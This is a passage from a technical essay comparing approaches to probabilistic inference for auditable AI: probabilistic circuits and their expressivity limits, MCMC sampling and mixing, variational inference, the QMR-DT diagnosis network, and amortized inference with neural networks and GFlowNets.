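A designer can restrict the numbers in a model instead of its diagram. As the previous section described, Dagum and Luby showed that approximation is feasible when no conditional probability is extreme. Their algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting, which runs the model forward many times with the observed variables fixed at their observed values and weights each run by the probability of those observations given the rest of the run.

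Suppose every observation has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, whatever values its causes take. One observation can then make one run's weight at most twice another's, and five can make it at most 32 times as large. No single run dominates the estimate, so a moderate number of runs gives a good result. With 50 observations the factor can reach 2^50, or about 10^15, which is why the guarantee covers only a small number of observations.

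Deterministic rules violate the condition even for a single observation. Consider a model of a bank account in which the balance equals deposits minus withdrawals. If the machine is given only the balance and must infer the transactions, nearly every run produces transactions that add up to some other figure and so has weight zero.

Models that encode a lot of human knowledge contain many such rules. A person has one date of birth, a lorry can't be in two cities at once, and in Russell's Sybil program an honest person has exactly one login. Peharz points out that probability reduces to classical logic when every value is 0 or 1, so a model that contains any logic contains extreme probabilities. Softening the rules helps very little. If a designer replaces 1 and 0 with 0.999 and 0.001, three observations can still make one run's weight about a billion times another's.

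This is awkward for well-founded AI, because the guarantee fails when a model includes the rules that people can most easily state and check. Exact methods handle these rules better, because an algorithm that sums products can skip every product that contains a zero.

### Probabilistic circuits

A *probabilistic circuit* is a model that takes the form of a calculation. Its leaves are simple distributions, usually over one variable each. A product node multiplies the results of its branches, which amounts to treating them as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of its branches and so represents a mixture of possibilities. Two conditions keep inference cheap:

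- *Decomposability*: the branches of a product node have no variables in common.
- *Smoothness*: the branches of a sum node all cover the same variables.

The smallest interesting circuit has four leaves. Its root is a sum node that gives weight 0.4 to a wet spell and 0.6 to a dry spell. Each spell is a product node with one leaf for rain and one for the sprinkler. The table shows two passes through this circuit, the first for the probability of both rain and sprinkler and the second for the probability of the sprinkler alone.

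| Node | Rain and sprinkler | Sprinkler alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wet spell: rain leaf | 0.7 | 1 |
| Wet spell: sprinkler leaf | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wet spell: product | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Dry spell: rain leaf | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dry spell: sprinkler leaf | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dry spell: product | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Root: 0.4 × wet + 0.6 × dry | 0.064 | 0.40 |

The second pass changes only the two rain leaves, which both equal 1 because the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. Dividing the first pass's root value by the second's gives P(rain | sprinkler) = 0.064/0.40 = 0.16. The prior probability of rain is 0.34, so a running sprinkler is evidence against rain, even though the two are independent within each spell.

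One pass is enough because the summing in marginalisation can be done at the leaves. A sum node takes a weighted average of its branches, so the variable can be summed out within each branch before averaging. At a product node, decomposability ensures that only one branch contains the variable, so the sum is needed only in that branch. Repeating these steps moves the sum down to the leaves, where the total is 1. The time for a marginal is therefore proportional to the number of connections in the circuit, and a posterior takes two passes.

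Without decomposability, the method gives wrong answers. For example, if a product node had two rain leaves, each giving rain a probability of 0.7, the pass would return 1 × 1 = 1, but the correct total is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Smoothness matters less in practice, because a designer can usually repair a circuit that lacks it.

The additions and multiplications of variable elimination form a circuit of this kind, so every model of low treewidth has a small circuit. Some models of high treewidth, including the lawn with 40 causes, also have small circuits. Circuits are therefore the most general of the restricted models discussed here, and the best test of how much is lost by restricting the models.

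### Training circuits on text and images

Researchers usually learn circuits from data and compare how well they and neural networks predict new data. Many circuits for text are hidden Markov models, which are chains like the four rainy days, except that the variables are unseen and each produces one character or word. The treewidth stays low, but each unseen variable may need a huge number of values, or hidden states, to summarise the text so far. With h hidden states, the work per step grows as h².

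Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, reduced this to about 2h^(3/2) by replacing each full table of weights with two sparse ones. With 262,144 hidden states, each step takes about 270 million operations instead of 69 billion. On text8, a standard test of predicting text character by character, they could increase the number of hidden states from 32,768 to 524,288. Lower scores are better on all three tests below.

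| Test | Earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Best neural model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | at most 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 320.78 | 190.34 | at most 40.24 |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, bits per dimension | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |

A perplexity of 190 means the model's predictions of the next word or word fragment are about as uncertain as a choice among 190 equally likely options. The new circuits clearly improve on the old ones and generate a passage in about a hundredth of a second. But the neural models in the comparison, from 2021 and 2024, were already well ahead on everything except single characters.

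*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the gap to how a circuit makes predictions. The paper compares circuits with Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A circuit predicts the next word by averaging a limited number of fixed distributions, so its prediction is never more sharply peaked than the most peaked of them. Text often leaves only one or two plausible next words, which requires a sharply peaked prediction. A hidden Markov model given a Transformer's kind of output did about as well as a small Transformer on a collection of newspaper text, though not on a larger sample of Wikipedia. However, the altered model is no longer a circuit, and its marginals can no longer be computed in one pass.

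The other problem is that most large circuits combine variables in an order fixed in advance, whereas a Transformer's order depends on the text. Zhao and colleagues built two artificial datasets, one in which neighbouring symbols depended on each other and one in which distant symbols did. A circuit laid out for neighbours had a prediction loss of 3.158 on the first, close to the Transformer's 3.018, but 6.297 on the second. Joining circuits with different layouts under one sum node reduced the loss on a mixture of the two datasets from 6.219 to 5.431, but made no difference on the newspaper text.

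Training seems to leave much of a circuit's capacity unused. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measured how much information one part of an image gives about the rest under the distributions learned by circuits with 16 to 2,048 hidden states. Doubling the number of hidden states lets a circuit represent one more bit of this information, but the trained circuits gained only 0.23 bits per doubling on average. The largest circuit had learned 3.62 bits out of a possible 11, while the images contained at least 8.37. Better training might close some of that gap, so the present scores probably understate what circuits can do.

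Scaling also weakens the link with well-founded AI. The hidden states in the four-leaf circuit are a wet spell and a dry spell, which an auditor can understand and dispute. A trained circuit with half a million hidden states gives exact answers about its model, but nobody has said what those states mean.

### Distributions that need enormous circuits

The main objection to restricting the models is that restricted models cannot represent open-ended knowledge. Russell's Sybil program leaves open how many people exist and who owns which login, whereas a circuit needs a fixed list of variables. A designer could cap the number of people and write out every possibility, but the circuit might then be impractically large. For example, if VP ≠ VNP, no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can represent all the ways of matching n aircraft to n radar blips.

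Some distributions have no small circuit even though inference on them is easy. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (Martens and Medabalimi, 2014) proves this without any unproved assumption. Its example is a random road network that connects m towns without any loops, with every such network equally likely. A fast algorithm can compute any marginal of this distribution, yet no smooth and decomposable circuit of polynomial size can represent it or even approximate it closely.

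The proof first shows that a small circuit could be rewritten as a short sum of products, each of which divides the possible roads into two groups. It then shows that any such sum needs at least 2^(m/15120) products, where m is the number of towns. This lower bound passes a million only at about 300,000 towns, so the proof does not rule out usable circuits for ordinary maps.

These circuits can only add and multiply non-negative numbers. De Colnet and Mengel (2021) explain in *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* that allowing subtraction can make some circuits exponentially smaller while keeping most kinds of inference efficient. They also prove that, even with subtraction, some functions need exponentially large circuits if the order of combination is fixed, as it is in most of the large circuits that people train.

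Leland and Choi (2025) showed in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that converting a difficult model into an approximately correct circuit is NP-hard in general. A designer might want such a circuit in order to accept a known error once and do exact inference from then on. The result covers every error below 1/4, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and every kind of model whose marginals can be computed efficiently.

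The proof resembles the construction with φ in the previous section. It adds a new yes-or-no variable Y to a formula φ. The allowed settings, all equally likely, are those where Y and φ are both true, plus the one where Y is false and all the other variables are true. If φ has s solutions, the probability of Y is s/(s + 1), which is 0 when φ has no solution and at least 1/2 when it has one. A circuit with error below 1/4 would give Y a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second, so a single pass would reveal whether φ is satisfiable.

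Leland and Choi also considered circuits that can quickly find the single most likely explanation. These also need *determinism*, which means that at most one branch of each sum node is non-zero for any complete setting of the variables. The four-leaf circuit is not deterministic, because rain with the sprinkler on is possible in both spells. For some distributions, requiring determinism makes the smallest circuit exponentially larger, even if the designer tolerates a small error.

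### Tractable parts inside a larger system

Supporters of restricted models can argue that tractable parts are useful even in a system that is not tractable as a whole. In *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) put a circuit at the output of a diffusion language model, a neural network that fills in several missing words at once. Such networks normally choose each word independently of the others. If a sentence begins "He is from" and the next two words could be "San Diego" or "New York", independent choices can produce "San York".

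Li and colleagues multiply the network's score for each word by the circuit's probability for the whole sequence. Turning the results into proper probabilities requires a sum over every possible sequence. The circuit can compute this sum in one pass because each score applies to a single position and can be absorbed into that position's leaves. When the model had only 64 steps to write its answer, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 34.0 to 56.4 per cent. Training the circuit took about three hours on one graphics processor.

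This is good evidence that exact inference can improve a large neural system with little extra computation. Exact inference helps an auditor much less here, because the calculation starts from scores that an opaque network supplies. Well-founded AI would instead need a readable model with parts that a machine can solve exactly. For example, if fixing the values of 12 yes-or-no variables breaks a model into separate chains, the machine can solve the chains for each of the 4,096 settings and combine the results into an exact answer.

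The Sybil program has this kind of structure. Once we fix who owns each login and who is honest, we can calculate the probability of the recommendations by multiplying. But with a thousand people there are far too many possible ownerships to list, so the machine would have to use a sample of them.

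## The case for general-purpose approximation by sampling and optimisation

If a machine could draw possible ownerships from the Sybil program's posterior, a thousand independent draws would be enough to estimate the chance that two logins share an owner to within about three percentage points, however many possible ownerships there were. Supporters of general-purpose approximation therefore keep the rich model and look for ways to draw such samples, or to find a simpler distribution close to the posterior. Their methods work on almost any model, and the mathematics behind them is open to inspection.

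The hardness theorems rule out a method that works quickly on every model, but few people who use approximations expect one. Jaakkola and Jordan (1999), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, argued that exact and approximate inference can both be NP-hard without being equally hard. They compared inference to solid and fluid mechanics, where exact solutions are often infeasible but numerical approximations work well. They recommended looking for approximations that suit large classes of models, rather than expecting one method to be best for all of them.

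### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, draws its samples by a long random walk through the possible worlds. The walk needs a *proposal*, a distribution q(x, y) that suggests a next world y when the walk is at x. Let π(x) be the prior times the likelihood for world x. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then has three steps:

1. Draw a candidate y from the proposal.
2. Compute the ratio r = π(y) q(y, x) / (π(x) q(x, y)).
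3. Move to y if r is at least 1. Otherwise move with probability r, and stay at x if the move fails.

The posterior is π(x) divided by P(evidence), the sum that makes inference hard. The rule uses only the ratio of two values of π, so the sum cancels and the machine never has to compute it.

Three worlds are possible given the wet lawn: rain and sprinkler together (π = 0.06), rain only (π = 0.14) and sprinkler only (π = 0.24). Suppose the walk starts in the world with both and always proposes one of the other two at random. The table gives the probability that the walk is in each world after each step.

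| Steps | Both | Rain only | Sprinkler only | Rain in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.289 | 0.542 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.325 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| Exact posterior | 0.136 | 0.318 | 0.545 | 0.455 |

The rule works because, once the walk has reached the posterior, a move from one world to another is as likely as the reverse move. For example, the walk is then at "sprinkler only" with probability 0.24/0.44, and from there it moves to "both" with probability 1/2 × 0.06/0.24 = 1/8. It is at "both" with probability 0.06/0.44, and from there it moves to "sprinkler only" with probability 1/2. Each product is 0.03/0.44, so the two moves are equally likely. The same holds for any pair of worlds and any proposal, so a walk that has reached the posterior stays there.

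Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, give two further conditions that guarantee the walk converges. It must be able to reach every region with positive probability from wherever it starts, and it must not cycle through the worlds in a fixed order. The second condition rarely causes trouble, but deterministic rules can easily break the first. In the previous section's bank account example, deposits minus withdrawals must equal the known balance. If the walk proposes to change one transaction at a time, every candidate violates the balance and has probability zero, so the walk never moves. Proposing to change two transactions by matching amounts avoids this.

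### Walks that converge too slowly

The convergence theorem does not show how long convergence takes. The *mixing time* of a walk is the number of steps it needs before the probability of every event is within a chosen distance of its posterior probability.

We can bound the mixing time of some walks in advance. Roberts and Rosenthal describe a bound that applies when the probability distributions for the next step from different worlds overlap. In the lawn example, wherever the walk is now, it goes next to "rain only" with probability at least 2/7 and to "sprinkler only" with probability at least 1/2. At least 11/14 of the next step's probability is therefore the same for every starting point, so each step shrinks the influence of the start to at most 3/14 of its previous size. We therefore know, without computing the posterior, that after three steps every probability is within one percentage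 point of its exact value.

Larger models can behave very differently. Suppose the evidence makes it almost certain that two logins have the same owner, who is equally likely to be Alice or Bob. The walk proposes a new owner for one login at a time, so to get from Alice owning both to Bob owning both, it has to pass through an arrangement in which they own one each. If each of these split arrangements is 500,000 times less probable than either arrangement with a single owner, the walk has about a one in a million chance per step of crossing from Alice to Bob.

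The chance of at least one crossing in 100,000 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of runs, the machine's estimate is that Alice almost certainly owns both logins, when the correct probability is one half. Bob's ownership is a *missing mode*, a region of high posterior probability that the approximation gives almost no probability. Raising the chance of a crossing to 95 per cent takes about three million steps. Unless somebody already suspects that Bob might be the owner, the samples look just like those of a walk that has converged. Researchers have devised convergence diagnostics to try to tell whether a walk has converged or missed a mode.

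Chavez and Cooper described the same trouble in Bayesian networks in 1990. They discussed a method now called Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others. In tests, the number of trials it needed grew without limit as the probabilities in the network approached 0 or 1. Rules that almost always hold therefore cause difficulties for Gibbs sampling, as they did for likelihood weighting.

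Dagum and Chavez proved that a walk of this kind converges quickly if the dependencies in a network are weak overall. For each variable, they took the largest factor by which its direct causes can change its probabilities. The running time grows as the fourth power of the product of these factors. With fifty variables, the product is about 117 if each factor is 1.1, but about 10^15 if each is 2. Exact inference stays NP-hard even for severely restricted networks of this class, so sampling has a provable advantage on them if P ≠ NP. The drawback is that models with such weak dependencies are seldom worth building.

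A better proposal can help much more than a faster computer. If the walk sometimes proposes moving both logins to a new owner together, it can cross from Alice to Bob in one step. *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (Milch and Russell, 2012) presents a sampler built around this idea. Earlier systems for matching records or tracking objects needed custom code for each application. This sampler accepts any model written in a general modelling language, works out which parts of the acceptance ratio a given move affects, and lets the user supply the proposals. At deciding which citations refer to the same publication, it compared favourably with a system written for that task.

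This division of labour suits well-founded AI because a poor proposal can slow the walk but can't change the distribution it converges to, as long as the walk can still reach every relevant world. An auditor therefore needs to trust only the model and a short acceptance rule. But the speed depends on a person knowing which logins belong together, and that knowledge is specific to the problem. The system that monitors the nuclear test ban needed its own inference algorithm for much the same reason. We also can't expect to automate the choice of proposals for all models, because a walk that always mixed quickly would also solve the formula φ in the hardness construction.

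### A walk with a guarantee

The best example of MCMC approximating an intractable sum is the permanent, which sums over all matchings of aircraft to radar blips. *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix* (Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, 2004) shows how to approximate it in polynomial time using a random walk. The method is easiest to follow when each pairing of an aircraft with a blip is either possible or impossible, so that the permanent counts the complete matchings.

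The walk can't easily get from one complete matching to another by small changes, so it also visits matchings that leave one aircraft and one blip unmatched. It can break up a pair, join the unmatched aircraft and blip, or give the unmatched aircraft a blip that belongs to another. But these incomplete matchings may vastly outnumber the complete ones. Jerrum and colleagues draw a pattern of k hexagons in a row that has one complete matching and 2^k incomplete ones with the same two ends unmatched. With 40 hexagons, an unweighted walk would be at the complete matching less than once in a trillion steps.

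They corrected for this by giving each incomplete matching a weight that depends on which aircraft and blip it omits. With the right weights, each of the n² possible omissions has the same total probability as all the complete matchings together, and the walk is at a complete matching once in every n² + 1 steps on average. For 20 aircraft that is once in 401. The right weights are ratios between sums of the same kind as the permanent, so nobody knows them at the outset. The algorithm learns them in stages:

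1. It treats every pairing as possible. There are then n! complete matchings, and every weight is exactly n.
2. It makes the impossible pairings slightly less probable, runs the walk, and corrects the weights according to how often each omission occurs.
3. It repeats the second step until an impossible pairing counts for only 1/n!. All the complete matchings that contain one now add at most 1 to the total.
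4. It estimates from the samples how much the total shrank at each stage, and multiplies n! by all these ratios.

Jerrum and colleagues proved that the walk mixes quickly by imagining a flow between every pair of matchings and routing it so that no single move carries too much. No such routing exists for the walk between Alice and Bob, because all the flow between them must pass through the improbable split arrangements.

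In 2004 the running time grew roughly as n^10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ivona Bezáková and colleagues reduced it to n^7 in 2008, and it stayed there for almost two decades. Chen, Vigoda and Yang (2026), in *Faster FPRAS for the Permanent via Restricted Poincaré Inequalities and Coupled Flows*, reduced it to n^6 in August, after exploratory discussions with GPT-5.6 Pro. (An FPRAS, or fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme, is an algorithm with the kind of guarantee described here.) A month later Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduced it to n^3 in *An Õ(n^3)-time FPRAS for the Permanent*.

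For 100 aircraft, the leading term has fallen from 10^20 to a million. At 10 per cent accuracy, the omitted factors multiply that by about ten million, even if the hidden constant is only 1. The total is then about 10^13 operations, which a modern computer can manage, whereas the best exact method needs roughly 10^32.

A designer of well-founded AI would want this kind of guarantee, since it sets the accuracy, the chance of failure and the running time before the machine starts. Repeating the calculation and taking the median makes the chance of failure as small as one likes. But Andrei Broder proposed a walk over matchings in 1986, and specialists took about fifteen years to find a version that provably works for every table. Engineers who write a new probabilistic program can't wait that long for a theorem about it, and most run MCMC without one.

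### Variational inference and the evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the walk with an optimisation. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, and the machine searches the family for the member q that is closest to the posterior. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, review the method and its usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Write z for the unseen causes, x for the evidence and E for an average over causes drawn from q. The divergence of q from the posterior p(z | x) is

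KL(q‖p) = E[log q(z)] − E[log p(z | x)]

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The machine can't compute it directly, because it doesn't know the posterior. But Bayes' rule says that p(z | x) = p(z, x)/p(x), and substituting this gives

KL(q‖p) = E[log q(z)] − E[log p(z, x)] + log p(x)

The last term is the logarithm of P(evidence), the intractable sum. It does not depend on q, so the machine can ignore it while it searches. Moving it to one side gives

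log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖p), where ELBO(q) = E[log p(z, x)] − E[log q(z)]

ELBO(q), the *evidence lower bound*, can't exceed log p(x) because the divergence is never negative. The machine can estimate the ELBO from the model alone, and raising it reduces the divergence by the same amount.

The most common family treats all the causes as independent. Blei and colleagues describe a standard algorithm for it, which adjusts the distribution of one cause at a time while holding the others fixed. Each adjustment never lowers the ELBO, so the search settles at a point that no single adjustment can improve, though it may not be the best point. In one of their examples, ten random starting points led to ten different values of the ELBO.

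The independence assumption can cause large errors, as the wet lawn example shows. The posterior rules out a world with neither rain nor sprinkler, so the divergence would be infinite if q gave that world any probability. When rain and sprinkler are independent under q, q can exclude that world only by making one of them certain. The best choice is to make the sprinkler certain and give rain a probability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.24) = 0.2, when the correct answer is 0.45. The resulting lower bound on P(wet) is 0.30, while the true value is 0.44.

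A second solution makes rain certain and gives the sprinkler probability 0.3. It is worse, with a bound of 0.20, but a search that starts there stays there. Two machines given the same model and the same wet grass could therefore give different answers, with the sprinkler certain in one and rain certain in the other.

### An approximation that is too narrow

The direction of the divergence explains these errors. KL(q‖p) averages over worlds drawn from q, so it heavily penalises q for giving probability to worlds that are very improbable under the posterior. It penalises q much less for leaving out worlds that are likely under the posterior, because those worlds then have little weight in the average. The best q therefore tends to be a narrower distribution that fits inside the posterior. Blei and colleagues illustrate this with two strongly correlated quantities, for which the best independent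 approximation has the right averages but too little spread.

Suppose the quantities are the pressures in two connected tanks, measured from their normal level. Given the evidence, each has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. If we knew the second pressure exactly, the variance of the first would fall to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. An approximation that treats the pressures as independent gives the first this same variance even though we don't know the second. The algorithm averages the logarithm of the posterior over the second pressure, which produces a Gaussian with variance 0.0975 for the first, however uncertain the second is.

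If a tank bursts at a pressure above 2, the consequences are serious.

| | Exact posterior | Independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first pressure | 1 | 0.0975 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.312 |
| Distance from 0 to 2, in standard deviations | 2 | 6.4 |
| Chance that the first pressure exceeds 2 | 2.3% | less than one in ten billion |

The auditor's rule forbids any action with more than a one per cent chance of injury. Under the exact posterior, this action exceeds that limit, but the machine goes ahead because it underestimates the danger by a factor of about 300 million. Its best guess for the pressure is exactly right, so checks on its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

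For many purposes this narrowness matters little. Blei and colleagues cite several studies in which variational inference predicted new data about as well as its competitors, and they recommend it for jobs such as fitting a model of a billion documents for a search engine. When they sorted 10,000 images into 30 groups by colour, variational inference was orders of magnitude faster than a widely used MCMC program. They would choose MCMC for a small data set that took 20 years to collect, where precision matters more than speed. Estimates of rare harm also require that precision, because they depend on the tails of the distribution rather than its centre.

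A designer can reduce the bias by using a richer family of distributions. Some families let chosen causes depend on each other, and others mix several simple distributions, so that one component could cover rain and another the sprinkler. The optimisation becomes harder as the family grows, and with a family rich enough to match every posterior, it would be as hard as exact inference.

### The QMR-DT network

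In the 1990s, researchers tested both approaches on QMR-DT, a realistic model for medical diagnosis. Michael Shwe and colleagues built it in 1991 from Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a diagnostic system that drew on expert knowledge and statistics. QMR-DT covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. In the model, diseases occur independently, and each disease a patient has may cause any of its associated findings. A doctor could read and dispute every number in it, which makes QMR-DT a good early example of the kind of model Russell wants.

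Its structure resembles many lawns with overlapping sets of causes. A finding is absent only if every disease present fails to produce it and so does everything outside the model. If two diseases produce a cough with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, and other causes do so with probability 0.01, a patient with both diseases has no cough with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.35. Negative findings are easy to handle because each one multiplies the probability by a separate factor for each disease.

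A positive finding has probability one minus such a product. Multiplying out k positive findings gives 2^k terms, about a million for 20 findings and 69 billion for 36. David Heckerman's Quickscore algorithm used the model's structure, but its running time still grew exponentially with the number of positive findings, and it could handle only about 20. General exact methods did worse, because in typical hard cases they would have had to handle about 150 variables at once.

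The hard cases were 48 published diagnostic puzzles from clinical conferences, with a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. Faster hardware has since cut that time, but each additional positive finding can still double the work.

Researchers tried sampling first. In 1990, Blackford Middleton and colleagues used an enhanced form of likelihood weighting and found it unsatisfactory on these cases. Shwe and Gregory Cooper improved it the following year and reported reasonable accuracy on two of the cases. Jaakkola and Jordan reimplemented the improved sampler and also tried Gibbs sampling, which did worse.

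Their own variational method bounded the probability of a positive finding instead of fitting an independent distribution. Plotted against the combined strength of the diseases present, the logarithm of this probability is a curve that bends downwards, so any tangent lies on or above it. Replacing the curve with a tangent gives an upper bound on the probability, and this bound splits into one factor per disease, just as the probability of a negative finding does. The algorithm picks the tangents that make the overall bound tightest, then restores the exact formula for the findings where the replacement loosens the bound most. A related inequality gives lower bounds.

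Only four of the 48 cases had few enough positive findings for an exact answer. On these, Quickscore took 26.9 seconds on average, while the variational method took 0.11 seconds when it treated eight findings exactly. The variational method's ranking of diseases was close to the correct one, and its first 23 diseases included the 20 most probable.

Nobody knew the right answer for the other 44 cases. Jaakkola and Jordan ran the sampler twice on every case, with 400,000 samples each time, and the two runs often gave different probabilities for the same disease. In many cases the sampler's estimate of the probability of the findings also fell well outside the variational bounds. Those bounds are mathematically certain, so the estimates had to be wrong. Jaakkola and Jordan suspected that the sampler had settled in the wrong mode.

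In 24 of the 48 cases, both runs agreed approximately with the bounds. Jaakkola and Jordan used the long runs on these cases as a stand-in for the truth and compared two quick methods against it. The variational method took 0.29 seconds per case, and its top 30 diseases included the 20 most probable. The sampler ran for 8.83 seconds per case, and only its top 70 included the same 20. The variational method clearly did better, but the selection of cases favoured it because the bounds used to choose them came from that method. The other 24 cases had no reliable reference for comparison.

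The rankings also came without guarantees. Jaakkola and Jordan could combine their upper and lower bounds into an interval certain to contain a disease's posterior probability, but over all 48 cases the interval was narrow for about a third of the diseases and gave no information for nearly half. They blamed much of this on rounding errors in the Quickscore routine that handled the findings treated exactly, so a better implementation might have produced narrower intervals.

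A partial guarantee is still useful to an auditor. A machine that has guaranteed bounds for a third of the diseases can use those and refer the rest to a doctor, without assuming that the approximation has converged. Without the bounds, QMR-DT would have been a readable model with two fast inference methods that gave different answers, and there would have been no way to choose between them.

### Error that shrinks and error that stays

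For the tanks, Gibbs sampling would redraw each pressure in turn given the other. Each round multiplies the influence of the starting point by 0.95², or about 0.90, so less than one per cent of it remains after 45 rounds. A run of 100,000 rounds is equivalent to at least 5,000 independent samples and would give a 2.3 per cent chance of a burst, with an error of about 0.2 percentage points. The approximation that treats the pressures as independent gives a chance of less than one in ten billion, however long the optimiser runs.

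For the logins, both methods are likely to miss a mode at first. An independent approximation treats the two logins separately, so it has to concentrate on either Alice or Bob to avoid giving too much probability to the split arrangements. It never recovers the other mode if it keeps the same independent family. The random walk will reach Bob after a million steps on average, and its estimate will then gradually become more accurate.

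So MCMC seems the better foundation for a system whose designers want to prove things about it, since its error disappears with enough computation and the bias of a fixed variational family does not. But this advantage is smaller than it looks when the system has a deadline. Without a bound on the mixing time, nobody can tell whether a given run is like the tanks or like the logins, so the guarantee reaches only level 6 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Variational error at least tends in a known direction, towards too little spread, so a cautious designer can allow for it, although not by a known amount.

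Estimating the probability of a rare event takes many samples, even with a walk that mixes perfectly. A thousand independent samples are enough to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent risk. Estimating a one-in-a-million risk to within about 10 per cent takes around 100 million, because only about one sample in a million contains the event. A designer can reduce the number by sampling dangerous worlds more often and reweighting the samples, but that again requires knowing where those worlds are.

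Since the two methods fail in different ways, combining them can help. Jaakkola and Jordan's bounds exposed poor samples that would otherwise have passed as good, and the pair also suggested starting a sampler from a variational answer. Neither step changes the model or makes it harder to interpret. But the computation must still start again with each new set of observations. This is manageable when a doctor can wait a few seconds for a diagnosis, but not when a machine must revise its beliefs many times a second and can't take a million steps for each revision.

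## The case for training a neural network to do the inference

NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 satellite measures about a million light spectra a day, and each one needs its own Bayesian calculation to estimate how much carbon dioxide the air contains. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives this as an example of a problem suited to amortized inference. Engineers train a neural network on many examples of the problem, instead of starting a new random walk or optimisation for every spectrum. This *inference network* then returns an approximate posterior for any new observation almost at once.

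Training takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once. If it takes ten hours and a random walk takes a minute for each observation, the network saves time overall after 600 observations. In the applications that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues review, training an estimator took between a few minutes and a few hours, and it then typically produced estimates at least a hundred times faster than older methods. One network took three minutes to turn a million observations of sea-surface temperature into estimates and 95 per cent intervals for over 2,000 regions of the ocean.

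### Learning from simulated examples

A probabilistic model can supply its own training data, because anyone can run it forwards from causes to observations. Training has four steps:

1. Draw a setting of the causes from the prior.
2. Run the model to simulate an observation from those causes.
3. Show the network only the observation. It outputs a distribution q(cause | observation), and its loss is −log q for the causes that really produced the observation.
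4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the average loss, and repeat.

In a thousand simulated days of the lawn example from the first section, the grass is wet on about 440, and it rains on 200 of those. If the network answers "rain with probability r" whenever the grass is wet, its total loss on the wet days is −200 log r − 240 log(1 − r). With natural logarithms, this is 375 at r = 0.2 and 574 at r = 0.9. The minimum, 303, is at r = 200/440, or about 0.45, the answer Bayes' rule gives. Training fits the network's answer to the frequency of rain among the simulated wet days, without anyone having to compute P(evidence).

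The same holds for any model. Write z for the causes, x for the observation and p(z | x) for the exact posterior. For a given x, the average loss is

E[−log q(z | x)] = E[−log p(z | x)] + KL(p‖q)

where E averages over causes drawn from the exact posterior. The first term on the right depends only on the model, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is smallest when q equals p, so the exact posterior has the lowest possible loss for every observation the model can produce.

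This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in variational inference, which averages over worlds drawn from q. This direction heavily penalizes q for giving too little probability to worlds that are likely under the posterior. A network that can't express the exact posterior therefore tends to spread its probability too widely and cover every mode, where variational inference would concentrate on one.

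For the two connected tanks, a network that had to treat the pressures as independent would learn the correct variance of 1 for each. Unlike the variational approximation, it would then give the correct chance that the first pressure exceeds 2. But it would put the chance that both pressures exceed 2 at about 0.05 per cent, when the correct figure is about 1.6 per cent, so it would still mislead an auditor concerned about both tanks bursting together.

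Another weakness is that the network trains on each observation only as often as the model generates it. For an observation that occurs once in a million runs, the network's answer depends almost entirely on how well it generalises from other observations.

### Learning from an unnormalised posterior

Simulation cannot supply useful training examples when the unseen cause is a scientific theory and the observation is everything people have recorded about the world. One would have to draw theories at random and simulate a complete record from each, and none of those records would resemble ours. The network has to learn the posterior for our single data set, and nobody has theories drawn from that posterior to train it on.

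For any particular theory, though, one can often compute or estimate the prior times the likelihood, which is the posterior before dividing by the normalising sum. A second kind of training needs only this product. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, and applied them to designing molecules. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, and training aims to make the probability of generating each finished object proportional to a given positive score. If the objects are theories and the score is the prior times the likelihood, the network is trained to sample theories from the posterior.

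GFlowNets have several training objectives. The simplest to follow applies when there is only one way to build each object. Let R(z) be the score of object z, let q(z) be the product of the network's probabilities for the steps that build it, and let C be one extra number that training can adjust. The loss for z is

(log C + log q(z) − log R(z))²

If this is zero for every object, then C × q(z) = R(z), so q is proportional to the score. Since q adds up to 1, C must equal the sum of all the scores, which is P(evidence).

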